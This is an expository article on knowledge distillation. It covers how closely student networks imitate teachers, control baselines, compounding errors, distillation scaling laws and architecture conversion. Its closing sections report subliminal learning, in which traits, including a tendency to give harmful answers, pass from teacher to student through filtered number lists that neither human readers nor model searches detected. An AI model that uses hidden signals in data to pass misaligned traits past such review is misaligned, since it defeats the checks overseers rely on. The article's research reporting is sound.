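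Agreement on the distillation data was 78.95% after 300 epochs, or passes through that data, and 83.3% after 5,000. The last 4,000 epochs added only about two points. The longer runs also omitted weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, so the extra training may not account for the whole gain. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, lowered agreement.

They then gave the student a head start. If $\theta_t$ is the list of the teacher's trained weights and $\theta_r$ a list of random ones, the student started from

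$$\theta_s = \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_r$$

The student's starting weights are random at $\lambda = 0$ and identical to the teacher's at $\lambda = 1$. For $\lambda$ up to 0.25, training still produced a poor copy. At $\lambda = 0.375$, the loss fell to its lowest possible value and agreement with the teacher rose to nearly 100%.

A map of the loss around these weights suggests why. From a random start, or with a quarter of the teacher's weights mixed in, gradient descent settled in a valley of the loss where the lowest point was higher than in the teacher's valley. With a fraction of 0.375 or more, it started inside the teacher's valley. So the student could represent a good solution, but the optimiser could find it only from nearby.

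The jump also makes it harder to measure similarity by starting the student from a trained network. Moving a quarter of the way to the teacher's weights didn't produce a good copy, but moving a little further produced an almost perfect one. So if a student imitates $g$ well when it starts from one trained network but not from another, the two starting networks may differ only in which side of such a boundary they lie on.

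### How a network can appear far from itself

In these CIFAR-100 experiments, no ResNet-56 student got its disagreement with a ResNet-56 teacher down to 5% on test images, so the self-imitation baseline is undefined at that tolerance. The remaining error of more than 20% comes from the training method, since the teacher is itself a ResNet-56 and therefore computes something a ResNet-56 can compute.

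The error that remains after training can even rank teachers in an unexpected order. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 student agreed with a single ResNet-50 on 85.5% of test images and with an ensemble of five on 88.4%. If this error measured distance, a ResNet-50 would be closer to the ensemble than to another ResNet-50. Stanton and colleagues suggest that ensembling smooths out the scores of unlikely classes, which makes the outputs easier to match. Ensembling also averages out the quirks of individual training runs, which would have the same effect.

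An experimenter therefore can't judge similarity from a student's error or its agreement with the teacher alone. The experimenter also needs to compare both with the results for networks that weren't trained to copy this teacher.

| Control | How the experimenter trains it | What it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Student of an independent teacher | By the same distillation, from another network | Agreement that any well-distilled student would reach |
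| Retrained network | On the true labels, from the teacher's initial weights, with the data in a different order | Agreement due to shared architecture, data and initial weights |
| Student of a uniform teacher | With the distillation loss, but the "teacher" gives every class the same probability | Agreement due to softer labels and the accuracy they bring |

In Stanton and colleagues' augmentation experiments, students trained on the outputs of independent teachers often agreed with the ensemble nearly as well as students trained on the ensemble's outputs. Most of an 86% agreement may therefore be unrelated to imitation.

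Mason-Williams and colleagues used the other two controls. The uniform teacher amounts to label smoothing, a common way to keep classifiers from becoming overconfident. If it gets a tenth of the weight in a ten-class task, the student's target is 0.91 for the right class and 0.01 for each of the others. Training on these targets makes the student's predictions less confident, which can improve its accuracy, but gives it no information about any real teacher. A workshop paper, *Knowledge Distillation: The Functional Perspective*, also used teachers that output random noise. It found significant similarity to the real teacher for two of three architectures, though less than expected.

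The uniform teacher is a hard control to beat when comparing top answers, but an easy one when comparing probabilities. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, students trained with 90% of the weight on a uniform teacher had probabilities more than 13 times as far from the real teacher's as a retrained network's were. A distilled student that beats this control on a probability-based measure may have learned only that its teacher is confident. The retrained network is a better comparison for probabilities because it is about as confident as the teacher.

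### Four thousand more networks

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (revised 2026) extends the question to 4,189 image, sound and text models. Most of the students had their teacher's architecture and initial weights. The researchers trained ten students for each setting, at a temperature of 1, and counted a similarity as real only if the students were significantly closer to the teacher than both controls were on most measures.

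The table gives the share of test inputs on which each kind of network disagreed with the teacher, averaged over ten runs with the first teacher in each setting. The uniform column shows the best of three weightings, and the last column shows students with 90% of the weight on the teacher.

| Task and networks | Retrained | Uniform | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 4.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
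| Photographs in 200 classes, ResNet-50 | 15.3% | 19.0% | 15.1% |
| The same, teacher trained on altered images | 19.6% | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 26.4% | 25.9% | 23.5% |
| Spoken commands, VGGish | 14.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| City sounds, VGGish | 19.2% | 18.7% | 18.0% |
| Shakespeare by the character, Nano-GPT | 24.6% | 24.2% | 18.2% |

On images of house numbers, a student of the uniform teacher gave the real teacher's top answer as often as the distilled student did. Without that control, the distilled student's lead over the retrained network would have looked like successful imitation. On TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, distillation reduced disagreement by 0.2 points. The runs varied so little that this meets the paper's criteria for statistically supported transfer, but the paper calls it marginal.

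The second and third rows suggest why the effects are so small. The first TinyImageNet teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, with very high confidence in every answer. Its soft labels for those images were therefore nearly identical to the true labels, so the students, which trained on the same images, received little other information about its function. When the researchers trained the teacher on randomly altered images, its training accuracy fell to 84% while its test accuracy rose. Distillation then cut disagreement by about six points. The small effect with the first teacher reflects the distillation data and the temperature more than any limit on how closely one ResNet-50 can copy another.

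Raising the temperature had opposite effects in the two groups' experiments. Stanton and colleagues got better copies of their ResNet-56 ensembles at a temperature of 4 than at 1, while Mason-Williams and colleagues found that a higher temperature made copies of a small text model worse. Stanton and colleagues observed that the best temperature depends on how confident the teacher is on the distillation data, which may explain the difference. Their ResNet-56 teachers were nearly certain, so only a high temperature exposed the smaller scores they gave to other classes. The text model was right on 72% of its training characters, and its labels were already soft.

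The controls also show that accuracy and imitation are distinct. Students of the uniform teacher were often the most accurate. On house numbers, for example, they reached 95.7%, compared with 95.4% for the best distilled students. The distilled students were more accurate on ImageNet and the Shakespeare text.

### Students copy errors more visibly than correct answers

Mason-Williams and colleagues split the test inputs into those the teacher got right and those it got wrong, and measured how much distillation raised agreement on each. Whenever the increase was more than marginal, it was larger on the teacher's errors. When the teacher was trained on altered photographs, agreement on its errors rose by about 12 points over the best control, far more than agreement on its correct answers. For the Shakespeare model, the increases reached 10 points on errors and just over 2 on correct answers.

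They explain this with the derivative of the loss. For a wrong class $k$ at a temperature of 1, it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = q_k - \alpha p_k$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities and $\alpha$ is the weight on the teacher. Training on the true label alone would push $q_k$ towards zero, but the teacher's term pulls it towards $\alpha p_k$. Suppose the teacher gives the right class 0.4 and one wrong class 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the loss is smallest when the student gives them 0.7 and 0.3, which corrects the error. With $\alpha = 0.9$ it is smallest at 0.46 and 0.54, and the student repeats the error.

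An experiment with a planted mistake fits this account. The researchers replaced every "the" in a text model's training data with "tha", then trained students to imitate that model. In one test, the teacher wrote "tha" 454 times, while a retrained control without this teacher averaged 106. Students also averaged 106 with a weight of 0.1 on the teacher, but 199 with a weight of 0.5 and 436 with 0.9.

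The paper describes the asymmetry as a safety concern, since a student may inherit its teacher's faults while its overall accuracy looks fine. The planted mistake supports that concern. But the finding doesn't establish that students copy errors more readily than correct answers, because accurate networks already agree on most of what they get right. Suppose a control matches 95% of the teacher's correct answers and 50% of its errors. A perfect copy would raise the first figure by 5 points and the second by 50, so by the paper's definition it would show a severe bias towards errors.

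Shared mistakes may be better evidence of imitation than shared correct answers. A student can reach a correct answer by copying the teacher or by learning the task itself, but two networks are much less likely to make the same mistake independently.

### A patient teacher

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, argue that most students are trained too briefly and on the wrong inputs. They treat distillation as matching one function to another and leave the true labels out of the loss. The student and teacher receive exactly the same crop of each picture, mixup adds blends of real pictures, and training lasts far longer than usual.

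The main teacher was a 152-layer ResNet of double width, and the student was a ResNet-50 that took about a tenth of the computation to run. On four small and medium-sized photograph datasets, the student eventually reached the teacher's accuracy. Some runs lasted a million epochs without overfitting. On ImageNet, the student's accuracy rose from 80.3% after 300 epochs to 82.3% after 9,600, compared with the teacher's 83.0%. The common shortcut of computing the teacher's outputs only once, for a fixed view of each picture, gave a lower training loss on the smallest dataset but a less accurate student.

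These results cover only accuracy. Two networks with accuracies of 82.3% and 83.0% could still disagree on as many as 35% of images. Stanton and colleagues tried many of the same remedies, including identical inputs, mixup and longer training, and found that they raised accuracy but left a large gap in fidelity. But their longest run showed the student 250 million images, about a fiftieth of the number in Beyer and colleagues' longest ImageNet run. Far more training might have closed the gap, but we can't tell from the ImageNet run because its published results don't include agreement.

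Beyer and colleagues also show that the measured effort depends strongly on the training method. With Shampoo, an optimiser that takes better account of the curvature of the loss, the student reached the same accuracy in 1,200 epochs as it did in 4,800 with Adam. The benefit of starting from weights already trained on a larger collection of photographs depended on the length of the run. It added over two points of accuracy in short runs, made no difference at 1,200 epochs and slightly reduced accuracy at 4,800.

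Long training doesn't always give distillation an advantage. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that when the student trains on a very large number of tokens, distillation from the best-chosen teacher only matches ordinary training on the same amount of text, and distillation from other teachers does worse.

### Copies that show up on unfamiliar images

Ojha and colleagues confirmed on ImageNet that a distilled student agrees with its teacher only slightly more than an independently trained network does. They then looked for other kinds of resemblance between student and teacher and found a good deal.

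One experiment used a ResNet-50 teacher trained on pictures with randomly altered colours. This teacher gave the same answer before and after a colour change on 92.5% of test images, compared with 71.3% for a ResNet-18 trained alone on unaltered pictures. When the ResNet-18 also learned to match the teacher's probabilities, its figure rose to 82.1%, although its training included no altered pictures. A teacher without the colour training had a much weaker effect, so most of the improvement came from the first teacher in particular rather than from distillation in general.

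They also tested students on kinds of picture that neither network had trained on, such as sketches and silhouettes. On images reduced to their edges, a ResNet-18 trained independently agreed with a VGG-19 teacher 12% of the time. Some distillation methods raised this to 30% or more. The researchers suggest that there was more room for improvement than on ordinary ImageNet pictures, where the independent student already agreed with the teacher at least 75% of the time, compared with at most 40% on sketches.

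A test with digits shows the same contrast. The teacher had learned to read grey digits, digits on coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto photographs, while the students trained on grey digits alone. Each student was scored on how similarly it and the teacher divided the space between sample images, with 1 for a perfect match. Distillation raised the student's score from 0.91 to only 0.93 on grey digits, but from 0.42 to 0.67 on digits with coloured backgrounds.

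For a linear classifier, the teacher's exact outputs on familiar inputs can determine its answers on others. The sign of an output gives only the class, and many different boundaries could produce the same classes. The output's exact size also shows how far the input lies from the teacher's boundary. As with the two-input teacher in the last section, enough exact outputs determine all the weights, and a student that matches those outputs then matches the teacher everywhere. This is not guaranteed for deep networks, but the digit test suggests that something similar happens in part.

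A student's agreement with its teacher on ordinary test images can therefore understate how much it has copied. Many of the students in Stanton and colleagues' study disagreed with the teacher on about a fifth of the test set, so the low fidelity they measured is real. But comparing students with controls on easy images has little power to detect what the students did learn.

Ojha and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 students to imitate teachers of different designs, which comes close to using imitation as a test of similarity. They altered pictures to fool each teacher and counted how often the same pictures fooled the students. Pictures that fooled a ResNet-50 also fooled an independently trained student 44.2% of the time, and a student distilled from that ResNet-50 48% to 52% of the time. A VGG-19 teacher produced a similar increase, but a vision transformer teacher, which processes an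 image as a sequence of patches, produced none.

The researchers attribute this to the difference in architecture, but they didn't distil the transformer into a second transformer of the same design and run the same test. Without that baseline, the result doesn't show that a ResNet-18 is more like a VGG-19 than like a transformer, because the transformer's weaknesses may be hard for any student to pick up.

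## Language models and agents: what imitation costs and what it changes

Each choice a language model or an agent makes affects the situation that follows, so an early difference between a student and its teacher can lead to many more. This doesn't happen with an image classifier, because its error on one picture has no effect on how it classifies the next.

Suppose a teacher and a student always write their most likely token and, given the same text so far, choose differently 0.1% of the time, independently at each step. The chance that they write the same 1,000 tokens is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, so their texts differ in the other 63% of cases. Few of the image classifiers in the last section came close to 99.9% agreement, and even that isn't enough to reproduce a long answer reliably. If the differences were just as common but came in bursts of ten instead of independently, only about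 10% of the texts would contain any.

Language models usually sample their tokens, so even an exact copy would write different text from its teacher. The experimenter can compare probabilities instead. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the teacher's and student's probabilities for whole texts of $h$ tokens. The KL divergence between them is a sum over the steps:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{h} \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim P}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid s_k)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s_k)\big)\big]$$

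An average divergence of 0.001 per token therefore adds up to 1 over 1,000 tokens. Every $s_k$ in the formula is text that the teacher wrote. The sum measures how likely the student is to produce the teacher's texts, but gives little information about what the student does after writing something the teacher would never write.

### How small errors grow

In behavioural cloning, the student trains only on situations that the teacher reached. Its first error may take it somewhere that appears nowhere in its training data, where further errors are more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the harm can grow with the square of the task's length. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average chance that the student chooses differently from the teacher in a situation the teacher reached, and let each of the $h$ steps cost between 0 and 1. Then

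$$\text{student's cost} \le \text{teacher's cost} + h^2\varepsilon$$

Adding up the chance of an error over all $h$ steps shows that at most a fraction $h\varepsilon$ of runs contain one. An error can raise a run's total cost by at most $h$, so the average extra cost is at most $h^2\varepsilon$.

The number of mistakes can grow quadratically with the length of the sequence. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a formula for a student that predicts each symbol in a sequence from the one before. The formula applies when the teacher alternates between 0 and 1. After an error, every symbol the student writes is a mistake until another error puts it back in step with the teacher. The table gives the average number of mistakes if the student errs on 0.1% of steps.

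| Effect of an error | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on later steps | 0.1 | 1 |
| Out of step until the next error | 4.7 | 284 |
| Every later step is wrong | 4.9 | 368 |
| Upper limit, $h^2\varepsilon$ | 10 | 1,000 |

The alternating teacher's student produces a sequence that differs from the teacher's on 28% of the 1,000 symbols. But if the teacher continued from the student's text, the two would agree on 99.9% of next symbols. A fidelity figure for a language model or agent therefore means little unless the experimenter states where the text or actions before each choice came from.

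### When length does no harm

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behavioural cloning can avoid the quadratic growth if the student minimises the log loss, as language models do, instead of counting errors. Suppose the teacher always makes the same choice in the same situation. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{reward lost} \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

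where $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $R$ is the most reward a run can earn and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different functions the student could compute. The length of a run does not appear. With a million possible functions and $\delta = 0.05$, about 14,000 recorded runs guarantee that the student loses at most 1% of $R$, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

The limit can still depend on length through $R$ and $|\Pi|$. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then $R$ equals $h$ and the limit grows in proportion to length, not its square. If the student also has separate weights for every step, the logarithm of $|\Pi|$ grows with length too, and the limit is again quadratic in length. Language models avoid this quadratic growth because they use the same weights at every step.

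The proof considers whole runs. Until the student and the teacher first differ, they are in the same situations, so the chance that they ever differ is the same whichever of them is in control. A run in which they never differ loses nothing, and any other run loses at most $R$. The log loss summed over a run measures how likely the student is to produce that run, and the student's estimate of the teacher's runs improves with the number of recordings, however long they are. The 2010 bound remains correct for a given error rate per step, but it limits the chance of an error somewhere in the run by multiplying that rate by the run's length. Foster and colleagues limit this chance directly.

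The guarantee also requires that the student be able to compute the teacher's function exactly, which a small student of a large language model usually cannot do. If the best available student still errs at some rate per step, the harm from those errors can again grow with the length of the run, unless that student is close to the teacher over whole runs. Teachers that choose at random are also harder to imitate. The limit then falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, and if every step earns reward, the number of runs needed can grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this in the worst case, even one that queries the teacher during training.

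In their experiments, the students had the teacher's architecture but started from fresh random weights, as in the self-imitation baseline. Students learned to make a simulated stick figure walk and to play Beamrider, an Atari game. With reward scaled to the length of the run, they lost no more reward in long runs than in short ones. But when the task was to close a series of open brackets in the right order, students did worse on longer series. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the teacher having to compute a more complex function for longer series. A rough measure of complexity based on the teacher's weights also rose with length. So when fidelity falls with length, the cause may be a more complicated teacher rather than compounding errors.

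### Training on the student's own outputs

Another remedy is to train the student on the situations it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues call their version DAgger (dataset aggregation). The student first trains on the teacher's runs. It then attempts the task, and the experimenter records what the teacher would have done in each situation the student reached. The experimenter adds these actions to the data, retrains the student on the combined data and repeats the process.

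The benefit depends on whether the teacher can correct the student's errors. If a single error adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the teacher takes over afterwards, the student's extra cost is at most $uh\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the student's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. In a driving task where the teacher can steer back onto the road within a few steps, $u$ is small and the limit grows in proportion to the task's length. If one error ruins all later steps, $u$ can be as large as $h$, and the limit is quadratic again.

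A student language model can be trained on text it writes itself, with the teacher supplying probabilities for each token. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested such a method on students with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. About half of the training text came from the student. On five instruction-following tests, these students clearly outperformed students given ordinary fine-tuning, while students trained only on the teacher's text did not. On mathematics and common sense, the methods' average results did not differ significantly.

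However, the students that wrote some of their own text also learned from the teacher's probabilities. Another method that used those probabilities, with the reverse KL divergence, also did better than ordinary fine-tuning on all five instruction tests, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the students' own text.

Foster and colleagues prove that querying the teacher during training has no general advantage if the student can represent the teacher and uses the same weights at every step, though it can help in particular tasks. One of their examples is a two-step task in which the teacher's first choice follows a pattern that takes very many recordings to learn. A student that can query the teacher may ignore this pattern and learn to recover at the second step. It then earns the full reward without having copied the first choice, so the small amount of training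 it needed would be misleading as evidence of similarity.

Training on the student's own outputs also makes it harder to compare how much training different students need to imitate the teacher. Two students write different texts and so train on different inputs. If one needs fewer tokens than the other, it may have started closer to the teacher, or it may have written texts on which the teacher was easier to copy. Testing both on the same fixed texts would make the comparison fairer, even if their training inputs differ.

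### A scaling law for distillation

*Distillation Scaling Laws* gives a formula for how well a student of a given size predicts text after a given amount of distillation. The researchers fitted it to language models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, at a temperature of 1. Let $L_T$ and $L_S$ be the teacher's and student's average loss per token on real text that neither has seen. For a student with $N$ weights that trains on $n$ tokens,

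$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{n^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the results.

The formula sets the student's loss equal to the teacher's loss plus a gap. The last bracket shrinks the gap for larger students and longer training, and the factors before it widen the gap as the teacher improves. How fast it widens depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student could reach alone. The formula predicted the measured losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

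A better teacher therefore lowers one part of the student's loss and raises the other. In an invented example, three teachers have losses of 2.5, 2.2 and 2.0, and the same student falls short of them by 0.50, 0.73 and 0.98. The student's losses are then 3.00, 2.93 and 2.98, so the best teacher produces a worse student than the second-best. Researchers had already found this capacity gap in image classifiers. In the language-model experiments, the KL divergence between student and teacher rose with the teacher's capability in every case, and eventually it rose enough that the student no longer benefited from a better teacher.

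The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained on a lot of text can be as hard to imitate as a larger one with less training. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had used experiments with the older GPT-2 and Pythia models to propose a simpler rule, that the best teacher has about two and a half times as many weights as its student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* explains a rule of this kind as a special case that holds when each teacher's size and training data make the best use of the available computation. Ramesh and colleagues also found that the largest teacher was not always the best. Their student with 1.5 billion weights did best with a teacher of 7 billion rather than 14 billion.

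### Can the law measure distance?

An experimenter could use the formula to calculate how many tokens a student needs to come within a given distance of its teacher's loss, but that number is a weak measure of how similar the two models are. The formula describes a teacher only by its loss, so it predicts the same number of tokens for any two teachers with equal losses, even if they make entirely different mistakes. The experiments were unlikely to show whether such differences affect the number of tokens needed, because all the teachers shared one family of designs and learned from the same collection of text.

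The difference between the two losses also doesn't measure fidelity, since two models with equal losses can have different outputs. Some students in the experiments outperformed teachers smaller than themselves. The formula can't reproduce this exactly, because every part of the gap is positive.

The KL divergence measures fidelity, but it rises with the teacher's capability, so the same student appears further from a better teacher. This is expected because the students started from random weights and had more to learn from a better teacher. A self-imitation baseline with the same training budget would show how much of the divergence remains when the teacher and student share a design.

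The formula also implies that some gap remains after unlimited training. As $n$ grows, the term $B/n^\beta$ disappears but $A/N^\alpha$ stays, even for a student larger than its teacher. The paper argues that such a student should eventually match its teacher, because it can represent the teacher's function and will have seen enough of its outputs. The remaining gap is therefore more likely to be a flaw in the formula than a real limit. The 1% prediction error is also large relative to small gaps. On a loss of 2.3 it comes to 0.023, almost half of a 0.05 gap.

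### Better students may agree less with their teachers

Ramesh and colleagues also tested whether students that resemble their teachers perform better. They used models from the Qwen and Llama families and measured agreement on final answers. On four of six sets of mathematics problems, agreement did not correlate significantly with the student's performance. On the other two, the correlation was negative, at −0.63 and −0.37. None of the eight tests of common sense showed a significant correlation.

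They also compared the written reasoning by counting the word sequences that the student's and teacher's answers shared. This measure did not correlate significantly with performance on any test of mathematics or following instructions. A second measure, based on the sentences' meaning, ranked the students almost identically, so the result is not just due to rewording.

The paper suggests that effective students depart from their teachers' answers, but its correlations combine students of different sizes, and larger students agreed less with their teachers after distillation. If larger students were also more accurate, size alone could produce a negative correlation between agreement and accuracy, even if no student gained by departing from its teacher. The study compared distilled students with students given ordinary fine-tuning, but not with students distilled from an independent teacher,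 so it can't show how much of the agreement came from imitation.

The students did depend on the teacher's outputs. Adding a little random noise to the teacher's logits slightly reduced their accuracy on mathematics, and adding a lot nearly eliminated it, with one student of 0.5 billion weights falling from 56% to 6%. Students also did much worse when their teachers had not been trained on the task. A student can therefore depend on its teacher's outputs and still end up no closer to the teacher than a weaker student does.

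The form of the signal also determines what the student copies. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, small students that learned from the teacher's full probabilities were about as confident on real text as their accuracy justified. Students that learned only from the teacher's most likely token became overconfident on real text, because their training target put all the probability on one answer, but their confidence did match their accuracy at predicting the teacher's top choice. The better copy therefore depends on whether the experimenter wants to reproduce the teacher's choices or its uncertainty.

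### Converting one architecture into another

Most language models are transformers, networks in which attention layers let every token draw on all the tokens before it. Attention's computation grows with the square of the text's length. State-space and linear-attention models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size. Developers can train such a model from scratch, or they can convert a trained transformer by replacing its attention layers and training the result to imitate the original. Conversion can take far less text than the original training.

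A low token count does not by itself show that the two architectures compute nearly the same function, because most of the converted model may be the original transformer. In a standard transformer layer of width $d$, attention uses about $4d^2$ weights and the rest of the layer about $8d^2$. Replacing only the attention therefore keeps two-thirds of each layer's weights, and also the weights that represent the vocabulary. Developers can also copy some of the attention weights into the new layers. The student often trains to match the teacher's activations one layer at a time, which gives it more information than the teacher's outputs alone.

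Suppose a transformer was trained on 10 trillion tokens, and its converted version matches it after training on 10 billion (the numbers are invented). The conversion used 0.1% as many tokens as the original training. This would show that the new layers can learn to replace the old ones when the rest of the network already works. It wouldn't show that a state-space model with random weights could learn to imitate the transformer as quickly, or that a transformer and a state-space model trained separately would be similar.

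Two further runs would make the 10-billion-token figure easier to interpret. The first would keep the transformer's design, reset its attention layers to random weights and train them to imitate the original in the same way. If this took only 1 billion tokens, the change of architecture would have multiplied the training needed by ten, whereas if it also took 10 billion, the change would have added nothing. The second would start the converted model with random weights throughout, to show how much of the reduction in training came from the weights it kept.

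A converted model may match its teacher closely on the distillation data and still differ in function. The student's fixed-size running summary can't hold every detail of an arbitrarily long text, while attention lets the teacher use any token still available to it. If the distillation data contain only short texts, the student may match the teacher on those but fail to find a name or number from much earlier in a long document.

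### Losing ability by imitation

Imitation can make a student worse at tasks not in the distillation data. In experiments published on an online forum in 2026, researchers fine-tuned several language models on other models' answers to everyday chat questions. The students mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice questions and on following instructions, but some became much worse at mathematics problems that require long reasoning. Removing the few mathematics questions from the chat data made no difference.

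Weak teachers explain only part of this loss. Qwen students also lost mathematical ability after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, even though both teachers were stronger than the students. The trend across model pairs predicted a substantial loss even when student and teacher had equal ability.

The difference between the models' outputs did not explain the loss of ability well either. Perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, measures how surprising a text is to a model. The untrained student's perplexity on the teacher's answers predicted the loss only weakly. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher had a higher perplexity than its chat answers but did much less damage. The initial output difference, which the first part of a prequential code measures, is therefore a poor guide to how imitation will affect the student's other abilities.

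The researchers tentatively suggest that the student adopts the teacher's style of reasoning, which it has not practiced. Briefly training the student on its own earlier answers to chat questions usually restored most of its mathematical ability, as did supplying the opening of an answer in its original style. The chat answers contained little or no mathematics that could have retaught the skill, which suggests that the student still had the ability but had stopped using it well. Recovery was less complete for a Llama model with 70 billion weights when the researchers had trained all of its weights. Each test used 200 questions, so small differences between students could be due to chance.

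A student can thus become more like its teacher on chat questions and less like it on mathematics. An experimenter who measured fidelity only on chat would conclude that a student of Claude Opus 4.7 had moved closer to its teacher, even though the gap between their mathematics scores had grown. A complete account of imitation cost includes the abilities the student loses during training.

### Copying a skill and acquiring it

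Copying a skill can take far less computation than acquiring it did. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, this is especially true of skills learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A developer can train the original model to imitate the improved one using a tiny fraction of the computation that the reinforcement learning took. The author is less confident about pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and doubts that distillation could reproduce GPT-4.5 with a fifth of the computation. The author estimated these savings and did not measure them.

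Learning by imitation could take far fewer attempts than reinforcement learning. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, reinforcement learning needs a thousand attempts on average to find the first solution it can reward. A teacher that has already learned the skill can write out a solution every time.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* supports part of this for pretraining. If the teacher already exists, distillation often reaches a given loss with less computation and fewer tokens than ordinary training. This advantage disappears in very long training. It also disappears if the computation used to train the teacher is counted, because the student's savings depend on that earlier training.

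Quick imitation is therefore weak evidence that the student already had the skill. In the earlier parity example, a student could not feasibly find the ten relevant switches by gradient descent on the teacher's answers alone. If the teacher writes out its working, every answer names the ten switches. A student that can already count can then learn the rule from a few examples, even though it had no information beforehand about which switches mattered.

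An experimenter can test whether the student already had a skill by training it on data that could not have taught that skill. The mathematical recovery is informative because the student regained its ability from chat answers. A few worked solutions from a stronger teacher might have raised its scores just as quickly, but they could have either taught it new methods or brought back old ones.

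## How shared starting weights make imitation easier

A language model can acquire a trait from seemingly unrelated training data, as long as another copy of the same model wrote the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed one copy of a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy trained on the lists began to prefer owls too. A student's starting weights therefore affect what it learns from a teacher's outputs and how hard the teacher is to imitate.

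### A preference for owls, passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues began with a single language model. They made the teacher by instructing a copy of it to love owls. They put this in the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. They then asked the teacher to continue sequences of numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt, and asked it many differently worded questions about its favourite animal.

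Training on any numbers could change which animals a model names, so the study included a control student trained on numbers that the original model wrote without the system prompt. *Nature* published a version of the study in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student of a GPT-4.1 teacher named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control.

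The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. One student began to give harmful answers after training on numbers from a teacher that also gave harmful answers, although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The researchers found no traces of the traits in the many examples they read, and language models they asked to search the data couldn't reliably find any.

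Perhaps the best evidence against a hidden message about owls is that the numbers rarely changed the preferences of students based on other models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5. Transfer between different GPT models also mostly failed. The exception was transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained from the same checkpoint. According to the abstract of the *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, transfer requires base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

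*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a skill. A Qwen3.6 teacher that could count letters with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to unrelated instructions, and students were trained on those answers. A student based on the same model counted letters better than its control, which scored 26.6%, but far worse than the teacher. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron was able to learn the skill, since two epochs of direct training on letter counting brought it to 80.9%.

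### Why one step of imitation cannot lead away from the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why the starting weights matter. As an illustration, suppose a network has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, with a main output, $a + 2b$, and an auxiliary output, $3a - b$. A teacher trains on the main output alone, and one step of gradient descent raises $a$ by 0.1 and $b$ by 0.2. The main output rises by 0.5, and the auxiliary output rises by 0.1 even though the teacher didn't train on it.

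A student now starts from the original weights and trains only to match the teacher's auxiliary output. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent raises $a$ by 0.03 and lowers $b$ by 0.01, which makes the two auxiliary outputs equal. This moves $b$ in the wrong direction, but the student's main output still rises by 0.01.

A student with different wiring might again have a main output of $a + 2b$, but an auxiliary output of $-3a + b$. To raise its auxiliary output by the same 0.1, it lowers $a$ by 0.03 and raises $b$ by 0.01. This lowers its main output by 0.01, so imitating the teacher's auxiliary output has made its main output less like the teacher's.

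The general argument uses the same cancellation. Let $\Delta_T$ be the teacher's change in weights since the shared start. Let $J$ be a table of how much each output, on each distillation input, changes when each weight increases slightly. If the teacher has moved only a little, its outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by

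$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

and the overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The table $J$ determines both how the teacher's training altered the outputs and how the student converts the difference in outputs back into a change in weights. Because both networks have the same $J$ at the start, the result is a square and can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly towards the teacher if the teacher's outputs on the chosen inputs changed at all, and otherwise stays where it is.

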